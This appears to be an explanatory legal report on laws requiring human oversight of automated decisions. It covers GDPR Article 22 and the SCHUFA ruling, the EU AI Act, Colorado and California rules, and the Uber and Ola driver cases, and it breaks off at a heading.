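# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions: When the Law Requires It and How Contracts Provide for It

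## What human oversight duties are and what sets them off

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by people who can understand what it is doing and step in. Several laws now require some form of it when software makes or shapes decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a flat, a job interview or a welfare payment. The main examples are Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), and a Colorado statute that replaced the state's 2024 AI law before that law took effect. These laws share a purpose but differ considerably in what triggers the duty.

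Suppose a logistics company receives four hundred applications for a payroll clerk job. It uses a screening tool licensed from a software vendor to score each CV out of 100, and a recruiter opens the forty with the highest scores. One applicant scores 58, which is too low to be in that group, and two days later she gets a rejection email without anyone at the company having read her CV.

When an automated score takes a candidate off a shortlist, a person may have to review the decision. The reviewer could be the recruiter, a more senior colleague or someone at the vendor, and might have to look before the rejection email goes out or only if the candidate complains. The reviewer's powers also matter, because someone who can put her back on the shortlist helps her more than someone who can only explain the score.

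### Three designs of duty

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement, when they seriously affect a person. If a recruiter reads an applicant's CV, weighs it alongside the software's score and is free to disagree with the software, Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does this, the company needs one of a few permitted grounds for making the decision this way, and the applicant can generally insist on human intervention, meaning that a person hears her side after the decision and can change the result.

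California's new regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply the same test. As Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a tool counts as ADMT under the regulations only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A business covered by the rules must let people opt out of the tool or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, though some hiring uses are exempt from this requirement.

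The AI Act regulates systems even before they make any decision. Recruitment software falls into one of its high-risk categories. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it, and the company that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties apply whatever the outcome of the payroll clerk's application and without any request from her, but they do not entitle her to have someone reopen her file.

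Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a person who meets an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, a termination or materially worse terms, may request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" from the company that used the software. The company must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The right applies only to consequential decisions, which concern employment, credit, housing or another listed field, and only if the software materially influenced the decision, meaning that its output was a more than minimal factor and affected the outcome. If the person doesn't request a review, the company still owes them an explanatory notice but doesn't have to provide a reviewer.

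Oversight, in the AI Act's sense, concerns a system and lasts as long as the system is in use. Human review concerns one decision, usually after the affected person has asked for it. Human intervention is the GDPR's name for the right that follows a solely automated decision. A company can have oversight without review. An analyst at the logistics company might watch the tool's weekly rejection rates and have the power to switch it off, while nobody has the authority to reopen a single application. A company can also have review without oversight. Even conscientious appeals staff see only the cases of people who appeal, so they may miss that the tool has begun to mark down every CV with a gap in it.

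### The same recruiter under different laws

Now change one fact. The recruiter reads all four hundred CVs alongside their scores, understands what the scores mean and often overrules them.

The recruiter's involvement takes the rejections outside Article 22 in Europe and puts the tool entirely outside California's ADMT rules. It does not exempt the company from any duties under the AI Act, because the Act expects the people in charge of a high-risk system to do what he is doing.

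Colorado's law can also still apply when a person makes the decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) finds "no categorical human-review exception" in the statute, and observes that an employer would have little reason to use a tool whose output made only a trivial difference. The implementing rules, which the state's Department of Law adopted in November 2026, support the same reading. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may materially influence a decision when the person deciding reviews it, or when the tool narrows what that person considers. In the firm's example, which is close to the payroll clerk's case, software ranks several hundred candidates, and the manager who makes the decision looks at the ranking and mostly interviews those at the top.

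The law firm ZwillGen suggests, however, that if a reviewer examines every output together with the underlying inputs and exercises independent judgment, a company might be able to argue that the software did not materially influence the outcome. The statute gives this argument some support because it requires an actual effect on the result. Proving that there was no effect could be difficult, particularly if the recruiter saw the 58 before he saw the CV. When the attorney general's office consulted on the test in August, one of its two candidate standards presumed influence in such cases. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), an employer could have rebutted the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker had recorded an independent view before seeing the output.

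So the legal effect of a policy that "a human always makes the final decision" depends on which law applies. The policy may free an employer from the GDPR's restriction, and it may form part of compliance with the AI Act. In Colorado, a rejected applicant probably still has the right to a second look. The GDPR's restriction also gives companies a reason to add a person to the process, even one who does little more than click "approve", and courts have had to decide when that is enough to avoid the restriction.

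### Who holds which role

Each law assigns its duties by role, and the names overlap without quite matching.

The central role under the GDPR is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For the payroll job, the controller is the logistics company. The vendor is ordinarily a processor, which handles applicants' data on the controller's instructions. If the vendor also keeps the CVs to improve its scoring model for other customers, it is choosing its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use.

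The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as developers and users of AI systems. More exactly, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

Colorado law also uses the term "deployer", but its counterpart to the provider is the "developer", which the Colorado General Assembly defined broadly. The term includes anyone doing business in the state who sells, leases or licenses a covered tool, even a reseller that writes no code, and anyone who deliberately alters a tool so that it becomes a covered one.

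One vendor can therefore be a processor, a provider and a developer at once, and also a deployer if it screens its own job applicants with its product. The buyer's role can change too. The logistics company begins as a controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act and the Colorado law. If it puts its own brand on the tool and licenses it to its subcontractors, it takes on the duties of an AI Act provider and a Colorado developer, while remaining a deployer for its own hiring.

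Colorado does not treat a company as a developer if it makes a tool for internal purposes and offers it to no one else. The AI Act has no equivalent exception, so a company that builds a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider even if it is the only user.

### Why the parties need a contract

The duties that an applicant can invoke fall mostly on the buyer. The controller has to arrange human intervention, and the Colorado deployer has to offer human review. But the buyer of a screening tool usually has little more than the CVs, the scores and whatever the screen displays. The vendor has the model, the record of changes to it and the knowledge of what raises or lowers a score, and it also controls what the screen displays.

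Colorado's statute shows how far legislation closes this gap. A reviewer there must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors that produced it. The Colorado General Assembly accordingly obliged developers to give deployers a set of documents, which covers:

- intended uses and known harmful ones
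- known limitations
- categories of training data
- instructions for monitoring and human review
- whatever the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to consumers

That information is useful, but it is mainly about the product. The list does not expressly include the principal factors behind one applicant's score, and developers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the deployer they have done so. The list also does not cover the software's controls, so an employer that wants its reviewer to be able to reverse a rejection inside the system, or wants the vendor to preserve each score and the version of the model that produced it, has to negotiate for those things. The employer has thirty days after an adverse decision to describe the tool's role in it, so a vendor that takes six weeks to answer questions could leave the employer unable to give an accurate description in time.

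Sometimes the statute does not require an AI tool's suppliers to help the company that uses it. Barnes & Thornburg warn that recruiters may be using public AI tools without their employer's knowledge. If a recruiter uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank candidates, the employer may well become a deployer and take on a deployer's duties. The chatbot's maker must give the employer documentation only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product for such decisions.

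Many employers also have the vendor run the tool and send them a shortlist. The Colorado statute does not expressly address this arrangement, but the state's draft rules of October 2026 did. As Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) summarises them, the organisation that makes the consequential decision keeps the deployer's obligations even if a third party operates the software. The employer can contract with the vendor to assemble a file for the reviewer, but under that approach the employer keeps the duty.

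Colorado's statute divides fault between developer and deployer in discrimination claims, which gives both companies another reason to write things down. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) concludes that documentation, contracting and vendor management "will be central to compliance".

In Europe, employers need a contract partly because the AI Act's requirement that vendors design their high-risk products for oversight does not yet apply. An employer that wants an override button in 2026 therefore has to get the vendor to agree to provide one. The GDPR already binds the controller and requires a written contract between controller and processor.

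### What applies when

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the stage relevant to human oversight. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates, and *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the date for listed uses. For California, Taft's *Reminder* (2026) gives a compliance date of 1 January 2027, the same day Colorado's statute takes effect.

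| Position in December 2026 | Law | Date |
|---|---|---|
| In force | GDPR, Article 22 | Since 25 May 2018 |
| In force, but without its high-risk rules | EU AI Act | Since 1 August 2024; amended from 27 July 2026 |
| About to start | Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |
| About to start | California, ADMT regulations | 1 January 2027 |
| Starts later | EU AI Act, high-risk rules for listed uses, including employment | 2 December 2027 |
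| Starts later | EU AI Act, high-risk rules for AI built into products | 2 August 2028 |

Colorado's attorney general may be unable to enforce the state's law when it takes effect. The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court, and an order of 27 April 2026 limits enforcement in the meantime. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the attorney general may not investigate or bring a case over violations that occur up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continues. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the state's rules to make that request, though Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that it may not make one. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado adopted the rules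 on 19 November, so the period should end on 17 December. The order does not invalidate the statute, so an employer that rejects a payroll clerk in Colorado in early January will still owe her a human review if she asks for one, whether or not the attorney general can yet act on a refusal.

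## GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It also sets out three exceptions, the safeguards that go with them and a stricter rule for sensitive data. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover a credit score.

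### When the article applies

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles, gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. According to the recital, a decision "may include a measure", so the term covers more than formal acts such as a signed refusal. The email that rejected the payroll clerk applicant is clearly a decision. Her score of 58 is harder to classify because it looks more like an input to a decision than a decision itself.

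Article 22 mentions profiling, which in the GDPR means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, reliability or performance at work. The article does not apply to profiling alone, as when a shop sorts its customers into types but does nothing significant with the result. A decision can also be solely automated without any profiling, as when a speed camera system issues fines by itself.

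The main guidance on how serious the effect must be is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (WP251, 2018). The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, wrote them, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them when the GDPR took effect. Their examples of legal effects include the cancellation of a contract, the denial of housing benefit and a refusal of entry at a border. Similarly significant effects include losing access to credit, health services, a university place or a job. Most targeted advertising falls short of this, but the Working Party thought it could qualify if the advertiser exploited a known weakness, for example by repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone already in financial difficulty.

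### The exceptions and their safeguards

A controller may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception matters most in business, and the word "necessary" is its hardest part to interpret. WP251 interprets it strictly, so that an automated method is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive one exists. Its example of a case that might qualify is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically find suitable candidates without software to filter out irrelevant applications. The logistics company received four hundred. At three minutes each, a recruiter could read them in twenty hours, which is tedious but feasible.

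Consent is a weak basis for a hiring decision because it must be free as well as explicit, and European authorities doubt that job applicants can freely refuse something a prospective employer asks for. A law authorising the decision would remove the need for consent, but only legislators can pass one. Recital 71 mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of what such a law might permit.

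The safeguards depend on the exception.

| Ground for the decision | Who must provide safeguards | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a contract | The controller | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a way to contest the decision |
| Authorised by EU or national law | The legislature, in the authorising law | "Suitable measures", which Article 22 does not specify |
| Explicit consent | The controller | The same as for a contract |

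When a statute authorizes software to make a decision, Article 22 itself therefore does not guarantee the person refused a right to human review. Recital 71 lists human intervention among the safeguards that should apply "in any case", and legislatures have good reason to follow it, but a recital is not binding in the way an article is.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention means that a person has to actually reconsider the decision. WP251 calls for a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the result and who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything the person has added. The controller normally has one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and can take two more months in complex cases. If the logistics company relied on the contract exception, it would have to let the applicant explain, for example, that the software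 had misread four years of payroll work listed under an unfamiliar job title, and the reviewer would have to consider that explanation.

The GDPR further restricts solely automated decisions based on special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Such decisions are allowed only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of the data or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, so contractual necessity alone is not enough. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case. The Court of Justice held in a Lithuanian case in 2022 (C-184/20) that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly also count. CVs often contain such data, for example when an applicant lists a role as treasurer of a union branch or explains a gap by mentioning an operation.

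### Whether it is a prohibition

The phrase "right not to be subject" leaves it unclear what happens if nobody invokes the right. If Article 22 only lets people object, the logistics company may have software reject all 360 low-scoring applicants and wait for objections. If the article is a prohibition, the company needs one of the three grounds before it rejects anyone this way, and a data protection authority can act against it even if no applicant objects.

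The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021) that Article 22 gives people a right to object to such decisions rather than prohibiting them. The article's wording favours this reading, and so does its position in a section of the GDPR headed "Right to object and automated individual decision-making". The EU's directive on police data, adopted together with the GDPR, also supports this reading because its equivalent article, unlike Article 22, explicitly requires member states to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them.

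WP251 interprets Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person takes any action. The Court of Justice agreed in the SCHUFA case, calling it a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke individually. The main argument for this reading is the consent exception, since a company that could automate freely until someone objected would not need to ask for explicit consent first. Recital 71 also describes when the decisions it covers "should be allowed", which makes little sense if they are allowed anyway.

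### What human involvement must amount to

The GDPR does not define how much human involvement puts a decision outside Article 22, so the authorities set out a test in WP251. A controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The oversight must be meaningful. The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

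Human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22 if the person has not considered the case or cannot change the outcome. A recruiter who selects 360 names and clicks "confirm rejection" may have the authority to change the outcome, but he has not considered the individual applicants. His colleague might read every CV with care, but if company policy forbids her to shortlist anyone who scored below 70, she cannot change the outcome for an applicant who scored 58.

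It is less clear whether a recruiter has "actual influence" if he reads the CVs and has the power to disagree but almost never does. The phrase could refer to what he can do or to what he does in practice, and the authorities gave no rate of disagreement that would decide the question. Dutch courts judged arrangements of this kind when Uber and Ola drivers challenged decisions about their accounts and pay.

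WP251 also gives the example of a person who decides whether to grant a loan based on a profile produced by software. It classifies this as decision-making based on profiling, which it distinguishes from a solely automated decision. This reassured lenders, because a bank with a loan officer and a credit agency that only sent the officer a score could both conclude that Article 22 did not apply to them.

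### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency, a private company with data on nearly 70 million people. It sells lenders, landlords and phone companies a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan or meet some other commitment. SCHUFA calculates the score by comparing the person statistically with others who have similar characteristics, assuming that similar people will behave in similar ways.

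A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which declined to act against SCHUFA, so she sued the authority in the Wiesbaden administrative court.

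The Wiesbaden court questioned SCHUFA's account of its role. It reasoned that a bank might refuse a loan to someone with a good score for other reasons, such as a lack of security, but would refuse a consumer with a poor score in almost every case. The court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice answered yes on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, finding that the article's conditions were met. The term "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was automated and met the GDPR's definition of profiling. A poor score almost always led to a refusal, so the score itself significantly affected the consumer.

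The Court supported this reading by considering what would happen if only the bank's act counted as the decision. The score would then be mere preparation, and Article 22 would not apply to the company that produced it. If a bank employee signed the refusal, Article 22 might not apply to the bank either, even though the calculation had determined the outcome. The consumer also could not find out how the calculation worked. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information because it had made no decision, and the bank could not supply it because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and read Article 22 to close it.

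A company that supplies scores can therefore be the decision-maker, even if it never deals with the applicant and has no say over the loan. It then needs one of the three exceptions, and none of them easily fits a credit agency. The first requires a contract, and SCHUFA usually has none with the people it scores, although Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so one could argue that a loan agreement with the bank is enough. The second is consent, which must be freely given, and someone who needs a flat or a phone cannot easily refuse. The third is an authorising law. Germany had a provision on scoring, section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that court to examine the question.

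Soon after the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that the reasoning could extend to other tools, including AI that preselects job applications. In hiring, however, it matters whether the vendor is a controller or a processor. SCHUFA is a controller, with its own database and purposes, and the judgment concerns a score that one controller passes to another. If a hiring vendor is only a processor, the employer is already responsible for both the scoring and the rejection, so the gap in responsibility that the Court's argument addressed does not arise. A vendor that builds its own candidate profiles and sells them to many employers is in a similar position to SCHUFA.

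The ruling also weakens the protection an employer gets from having a recruiter at the end of the process. If the recruiter draws strongly on the score, an applicant can argue that the scoring was the decision, whatever the recruiter did afterwards. It is therefore no longer safe for employers to follow the loan officer example in WP251.

### How much reliance is enough, and who can prove it

The Court did not say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. The English phrase "draws strongly" may understate the requirement. German was the language of the case, and in the German text the contract must depend on the score *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively". The Court's only evidence was the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

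A high refusal rate among applicants with low credit scores is useful evidence that the score determines a bank's decisions, but it can mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of the 1,000 applicants who fall below a certain score. Its staff may be following the score, or they may have examined each file properly and found that most of these applicants were bad risks, as an accurate score would predict. Applicants whose score conflicts with the rest of their file, such as those with a low score but a secure salary and substantial savings, help distinguish the two explanations. If the bank refuses nearly all of them too, the score is determining the outcome, but if it lends to a fair share of them, someone is exercising judgment.

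An applicant has no access to that kind of evidence. She knows that the bank refused her and perhaps what her score was. The bank knows its own lending policy, and the agency can plausibly claim not to know how each customer uses its scores. The GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate their compliance, which helps her once it is clear that Article 22 applies. But in an ordinary damages claim, she may first have to show that the lender relied on the score. A data protection authority can get the evidence more easily because it can order both companies to hand over their records.

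The test also gives credit agencies a reason to collect assurances from their customers. After the judgment, SCHUFA reported that most of its customers considered its score important but not usually the sole deciding factor. That is not enough to put the score outside Article 22 under the Court's test, because a lender can draw strongly on a score while also considering other factors. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 will still want the lender to promise by contract not to give the score decisive weight, but whether the lender keeps that promise is a question of fact that the contract cannot settle.

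Austria's Supreme Administrative Court had to apply the test within weeks. The country's public employment service had developed software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. Advisers then decided what support each person should get, and officially had the last word. A lower court had treated the advisers' role as enough to keep the system outside Article 22. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside, relying on SCHUFA, because Article 22's application depended on how far the software's result determined what the advisers did. The employment service used the software itself, so the court applied the reliance test within a single organisation.

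### What Germany did next

To supply the missing legal basis, the German cabinet approved a bill in February 2024 that would have added section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, creating an exception to Article 22 for scoring under certain conditions. The bill would have barred scorers from using the GDPR's special categories of data, a person's name or address, data from social networks, or information about payments into and out of bank accounts, and from scoring minors. It would also have required them to tell people, on request, which data and criteria had gone into a score. The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended in early 2025.

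OQ's case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which held in November 2025 that SCHUFA owed her a fuller explanation of her score. Other consumers have sued SCHUFA for damages in the civil courts, with mixed results. One recurring obstacle is that claimants must show that a particular company relied on the score when it turned them away.

EU consumer law has since made this question less important for loans. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The lender must then explain the assessment, hear the consumer's view and review the decision if asked. The consumer does not have to prove that the processing was the only or main basis for the refusal. The right applies against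 the lender, so a consumer who wants the credit agency to justify a score must still rely on the SCHUFA ruling.

### Contesting a decision without knowing the reasons

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what to dispute. If the applicant in the payroll example learns nothing but her score of 58, she can only complain that it is unfair, because she does not know that the software wrongly counted a year of parental leave as unemployment.

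In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice considered how much a controller has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing inadequate. The agency cited trade secrecy and would not explain the assessment in useful detail. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It tied this entitlement to Article 22 because people need the information to express their view and contest the decision.

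A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not meet the requirement, because the recipient could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an employer might tell a job applicant that the software missed four years, and that counting them would have given her a score of 74 and put her on the shortlist, so she has something to correct. Such an explanation would not reveal every weakness in the tool, and it can be accurate for one applicant even if the model treats a whole group badly.

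Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the request. A controller that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the controller's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a man with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring procedure only in general terms and would not tell him what had counted against him. The authority objected that he could not meaningfully challenge the refusal.

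The GDPR's right to an explanation comes from Article 15 and applies only to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. The AI Act has a separate right to an explanation, which can apply even if a person made the final decision.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package on data called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, must still agree to the package. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed parts of the AI Act.

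The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the first of several drafts by the country chairing the talks, shows the Commission's wording. That wording would have removed the opening reference to a person's right and allowed a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to be "based solely on automated processing" only if it met one of the three existing grounds. The contract exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

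The second change was more important in practice. Article 22 now allows an automated decision if "the decision" is necessary for a contract, and the authorities have taken this to depend on whether the company could reasonably have decided without automation. The Commission's wording would remove that test. A bank cannot make a loan without deciding whether to lend, so the decision would nearly always be necessary, and software could make it even if a loan officer had time to do so. The twenty hours the logistics company's recruiter would need to read four hundred CVs would no longer matter. In a recital, the Commission did keep a limited duty to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but this did not require a comparison with human decision-making.

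The proposal also had a drafting flaw. It merged the first two paragraphs of Article 22 into one but did not update the paragraphs on safeguards and sensitive data, which both refer to exceptions in paragraph 2, a paragraph that would no longer have existed.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Lenders and online shops make many small decisions quickly, often to the customer's benefit, and the strict reading of "necessary" leaves them unsure whether they may automate them. The Commission also meant to keep the safeguards, so a customer refused by software could still insist that a person review the decision. The drawback is that a person would be involved only when a customer asked.

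Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objected that the new test would let the design of a service determine what is necessary, so that automation becomes lawful "simply because the business model depends on it". Domínguez de Olazábal works for the digital rights network EDRi, but the point is close to the data protection authorities' earlier position in WP251 and to the Court of Justice's ruling in a 2023 case against Meta. Interpreting the GDPR's general rule on contracts, the Court held that processing is necessary only if it is objectively indispensable and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the whole package in February 2026, which the Council's negotiators consulted when they revised their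 draft.

### Whether the Council dropped the change

The Council's first draft, dated 20 February 2026, appeared to drop the proposed changes to the "architecture" of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this, along with the apparent removal of other amendments to core parts of the GDPR.

Part of the proposal returned in April, in the second draft. The Council of the EU's note on that draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes the Article 22 amendment as "reinstated", but in a different form. At the request of several governments, the draft kept both the prohibition and the reference to a person's right, and left the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged. It moved the Commission's looser view of necessity to recital 38, which states that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it.

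The Council thus rejected the new structure but kept much of the substance of the contract change in a recital, which has less legal weight than an article. A recital helps a court interpret an article, but the Court of Justice has long held that it cannot justify departing from what the article provides. If a bank cited recital 38 in support of automated lending, a consumer could reply that the recital does not change the meaning of "necessary" in the article, and the *Meta* judgment would give that argument some support.

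Under the compromise in the third draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, the person would again have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision "unless such processing" meets one of the grounds. The draft also replaces the whole article, so the cross-references work again, and it keeps the safeguards and the rule on sensitive data in renumbered paragraphs. The words "such processing" are slightly awkward for lenders because they focus on whether the automated processing is necessary, while under recital 38 software need not be the only option. A court would have to reconcile the two.

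Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, presented that draft to the other governments on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Two weeks later, the presidency confirmed in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) that the fourth draft had changed neither the Article 22 amendment nor recital 38. Some governments thought the package too timid, and the presidency answered them with a long list of the draft's GDPR simplifications. The list did not include Article 22, so the presidency evidently did not regard what remained of the amendment as a major concession to business.

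A draft negotiating mandate for the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) went to member states' ambassadors on 26 June, and governments agreed a mandate on 21 October, under Ireland's presidency. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes changes on pseudonymised data, excessive requests from individuals, breach reporting and the use of personal data for AI. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* gives a similar account. Neither discusses a change to automated decisions.

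The contract exception could have changed again in the final negotiations, because governments reopened other parts of the June draft. In June the presidency refused to add an article on using personal data for AI, but by October there was one, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports, drawing on the campaign group noyb. The June draft is still good evidence of the Council's approach to Article 22.

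As of December 2026, none of these drafts has changed the law, and Article 22 still applies in its original form, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA. Parliament had not yet adopted its position in late October, and The Brussels Times reports that talks with the Council will begin only once it has. Even the Commission's version would not have reversed SCHUFA, because it did not change the meaning of "decision" or "solely". It would have given a score supplier a better chance of relying on the contract exception, but a supplier that did so would still have had to provide human intervention if the consumer asked for it.

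## The Uber and Ola cases: when human involvement is only nominal

Under WP251, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has actual influence on the result. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, over software that closed accounts, cut pay, allocated rides and profiled drivers. The courts had to decide what a company must show to prove that a person actually influenced such decisions. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber's team of human fraud checkers was enough, but in 2023 the Court of Appeal mostly disagreed.

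### Four closed accounts

According to a press report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*, four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, contested the closure of their accounts. Six British drivers sought data from Uber in a separate case, and another group sought data from Ola. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, and a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), supported the drivers.

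Uber had told each of the four drivers that it was closing their account for fraud and that the decision was final. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* gives the fullest account of how Uber made those decisions. Software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two employees of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to examine facts beyond the software's information. Three of the drivers received no details of what they had supposedly done. The fourth, whom the firm calls plaintiff 3, received a description of the behaviour and had an interview with Uber before it closed the account.

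The District Court accepted this process in March 2021. Both employees had to agree, according to *March 2021*, a case summary from the labour research foundation WageIndicator. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) reports that the court regarded their decision as meaningful human intervention. Uber's software could also block a driver temporarily before anyone had looked at the case. The court agreed that this step was automated, but held that a short block had no lasting effect and so did not affect the driver seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

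A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers within a week because their dismissals had been solely automated, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. That judgment is weak authority because Uber had not appeared, so the court did not test the drivers' evidence against Uber's. Uber said afterwards that it had only just learned of the case, according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*.

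### What the Court of Appeal found missing

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled on the four closed accounts and the two data cases. It found that Uber had closed three of the four accounts by solely automated means. Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, quotes the Court of Appeal's conclusion that the employees' reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

Uber had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were also no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

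Plaintiff 3 lost because it was undisputed that Uber had interviewed this driver, and the court thought the interview made actual human intervention plausible. Uber had therefore used the same process to make a human decision about one driver and solely automated decisions about the other three. The court examined what had happened in each case and did not consider a general description of the process sufficient.

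An interview is an imperfect sign of real involvement. An employee can interview a driver after making up their mind, while two careful analysts might study a driver's trips for an hour and clear the driver without interviewing anyone. To support a claim that its analysts worked this carefully, Uber could have produced their notes or the share of alerts they dismissed. Its explanation was too general for the court to tell whether the analysts worked carefully or simply confirmed what the software had found.

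### Who had to prove it

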